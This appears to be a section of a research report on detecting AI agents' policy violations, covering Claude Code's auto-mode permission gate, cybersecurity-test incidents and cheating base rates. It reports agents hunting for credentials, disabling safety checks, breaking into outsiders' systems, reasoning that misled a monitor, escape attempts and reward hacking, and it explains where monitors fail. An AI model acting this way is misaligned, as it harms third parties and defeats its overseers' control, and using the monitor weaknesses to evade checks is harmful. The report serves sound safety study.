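Violations are rarer in ordinary use than in experiments, where researchers label every run and choose how often an agent is tempted to break a policy. Most runs in ordinary use also have no label, so the evidence is mostly what developers choose to publish about their own monitors and incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published information about both.

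### A gate on real coding work

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a language model answers most of these requests instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this model as deciding whether each action may proceed, without forecasting later steps. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without this check. Every other action goes through a fast filter that leans toward blocking, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags.

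Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

By these figures, a flag from the fast filter multiplies the odds that an action is unauthorized by about 11, and a block that survives the second check by about 200. That is much better than any of the forecasting monitors achieved, but the gate's task is easier because it classifies a known action instead of predicting a future one.

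The 0.4% is a rate per call, so in a session with 100 such calls, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 33% if the errors were independent. Neither this account nor a later one gives the share of blocks that were right. If unauthorized actions made up 1 call in 1,000, about one in six blocks would be right. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

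The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

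Auto mode also has a separate probe that acts earlier. It scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions, and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The warning indicates exposure to an attack, but Sinha found that exposure is a poor guide to whether the agent will obey the instructions.

### How the gate compares with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with human review. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the loss of attention Axelsson expected, although the testers had less to lose than people working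 on their own projects.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. The percentages aren't base rates, because they exclude sessions that were never flagged. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the gate works, but the rate would be the same if most of those blocks were mistakes.

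### Obstacles before unauthorized actions

The two accounts describe eight actions that the gate blocked or would block, some adapted from Anthropic's incident log. In three of them, the agent had first met an obstacle. One agent could not log in to a service, so it searched the computer for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with the check switched off. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public website.

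An obstacle is therefore a plausible early sign of a violation, and it is easy to log. But failed commands are routine in programming, and the accounts don't include how often an agent met one and recovered harmlessly. Two other cases began with a vague request, such as "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In those cases, only a harmless lookup came before the unauthorized step.

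### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Much longer records come from tests in which Claude models had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents, with numbered actions for three of the runs.

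| Model | Early sign | Harm to outsiders | Actions between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reaches the internet (action 30) | Publishes a malicious software package (from about 1,395) | about 1,365 |
| Internal research model | Finds that its assigned target is down (486) | Starts breaking into other systems (772) | 286 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finds a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target (1,816) | Downloads users' email addresses (1,841) | 25 |

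Opus 4.7 had already spent about 1,800 actions failing to solve the exercise. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a machine that belonged to somebody else. In three of the four incidents, the model first got stuck.

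The lead times depend on what counts as the violation, because none of the instructions stated which systems were off limits. If the rule was to stay off the internet, Mythos 5 broke it at action 30 and the table shows no warning, but if the rule was not to harm outsiders, the same event came more than a thousand actions before the violation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the test (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It has also added a real-time check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The check treats an early sign as a violation in itself, so it can stop the agent without predicting what the agent would do next.

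### A warning sign that faded

Mythos 5 seemed to recognize the danger soon after it decided to publish the package. At action 82, it reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision, about 88% of its answers said they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

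A supervisor who relied on the model's own answers would have thought the risk was falling as the violation approached. The model's written reasoning was also misleading. An offline monitor that read it flagged only about 1% of the run's actions, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. The gate in auto mode, which never reads the agent's reasoning, would have denied 66% of the same actions.

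Leaving out the reasoning is not always better. In the research model's run, the offline monitor would have flagged the run only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. Auto mode would have denied just 7% of the model's actions, possibly because they looked like ordinary moves in the exercise.

Internal activations gave a faint signal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into text. During the Mythos 5 run, the model called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of those actions (19%) the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. To use the result as a warning, a team would also need the same count from runs whose surroundings really were simulated.

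### Reruns from the critical moments

Anthropic also restarted the models from chosen points in the incidents, which gives some idea of how likely the outcome already was at those points. When restarted just before it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment within five turns in about 45% of reruns.

After-the-fact readings of what led to an incident deserve some caution, because Anthropic's reading of the same logs changed within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The research model had stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name, and the report treated this as an encouraging sign about newer models. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off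 in only 5.5% of reruns. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

In some reruns, Mythos 5 was given a reminder of which systems were in scope. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% when three turns did. The model stopped in none of the reruns without a reminder. An early warning to the agent may therefore wear off long before a violation that is a thousand actions away.

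Changing the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty worked well if the change came early. In reruns from the point where the model found its target down, it always ended the task within four turns. In reruns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. Without a warning, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

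These continuations are better evidence about prevention than the incident logs alone, which can't show what an earlier stop would have changed. But they are short, and in the longer ones a language model invented the tool results. The earlier actions in each log may also have made the agent more likely to continue. None of the continuations shows whether a run that stopped would have stayed harmless for the remaining hours of the test.

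### The same signs in harmless runs

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A language model then reviewed those, and Anthropic found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 9.2 million is about one in 1.3 million. The first scan was deliberately broad, and many of the transcripts presumably came from agents that were supposed to use the internet, but the low rate shows that signs of internet access are weak evidence of a violation without information about what the agent is allowed to do.

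Biased reasoning is a more specific sign. Anthropic used a language model to find training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. Mild forms appeared in 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In one common form, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a forbidden shortcut. Mythos 5 showed a narrower sign in about 0.025% of its episodes, excusing reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated.

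The July review found that six of 141,006 test runs had reached real organizations. If the broader sign were present in 2% of all the runs, an alert based on it would flag about 2,800 to find the six. An alert based on the narrower sign would flag about 35 at that sign's rate. These numbers are only illustrative because the rates come from training episodes, which differ from cybersecurity tests. In many of the episodes, the agent also broke a constraint, so not all of them were harmless.

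Anthropic also recreated the exercise in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model said that something about its situation was fake. As a warning sign, this statement would have a recall of 100%, but that figure comes from reading only the runs that went wrong, a practice Boettiger and Hastings criticized. The statement is also true in a simulation, and models often made it without then causing severe harm.

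A monitor can flag these incidents just by recognizing the task. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked three of the incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. The classifiers would also block harmless runs of the exercise, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much.

### How far base rates differ

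Collections of incident reports can't supply a base rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model rated 3.4% of them as severe and 40.7% as negligible, but nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. In tests, the total number of runs is known, but the number of incidents counted still depends on the detector. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to label cheating in its evaluations, both in whole runs and in single actions, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

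The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). If a monitor caught 90% of the runs with cheating and wrongly flagged 10% of the runs without it, about 7% of its flags would be correct for GPT-6.2 Astra and 94% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, assuming that its error rates were the same for both models.

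A model's rate in one test also poorly predicts its rate in another. These results are from two of Anthropic's simulations. In the first, an automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the recreated exercise | Attempt to escape the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
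| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the exercise, Sonnet 4.6 was more than twice as likely as Sonnet 5 to cause severe harm, but less likely than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape. A company can't use a base rate from a public ranking to set an alert threshold for its own tasks.

The rate can also change during a single deployment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A monitor calibrated on agents working alone could therefore be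 badly wrong about the same agents in a team. But a supervisor can log which of its teammates' work each agent has seen, and in these networks that log would have identified a group at much higher risk.
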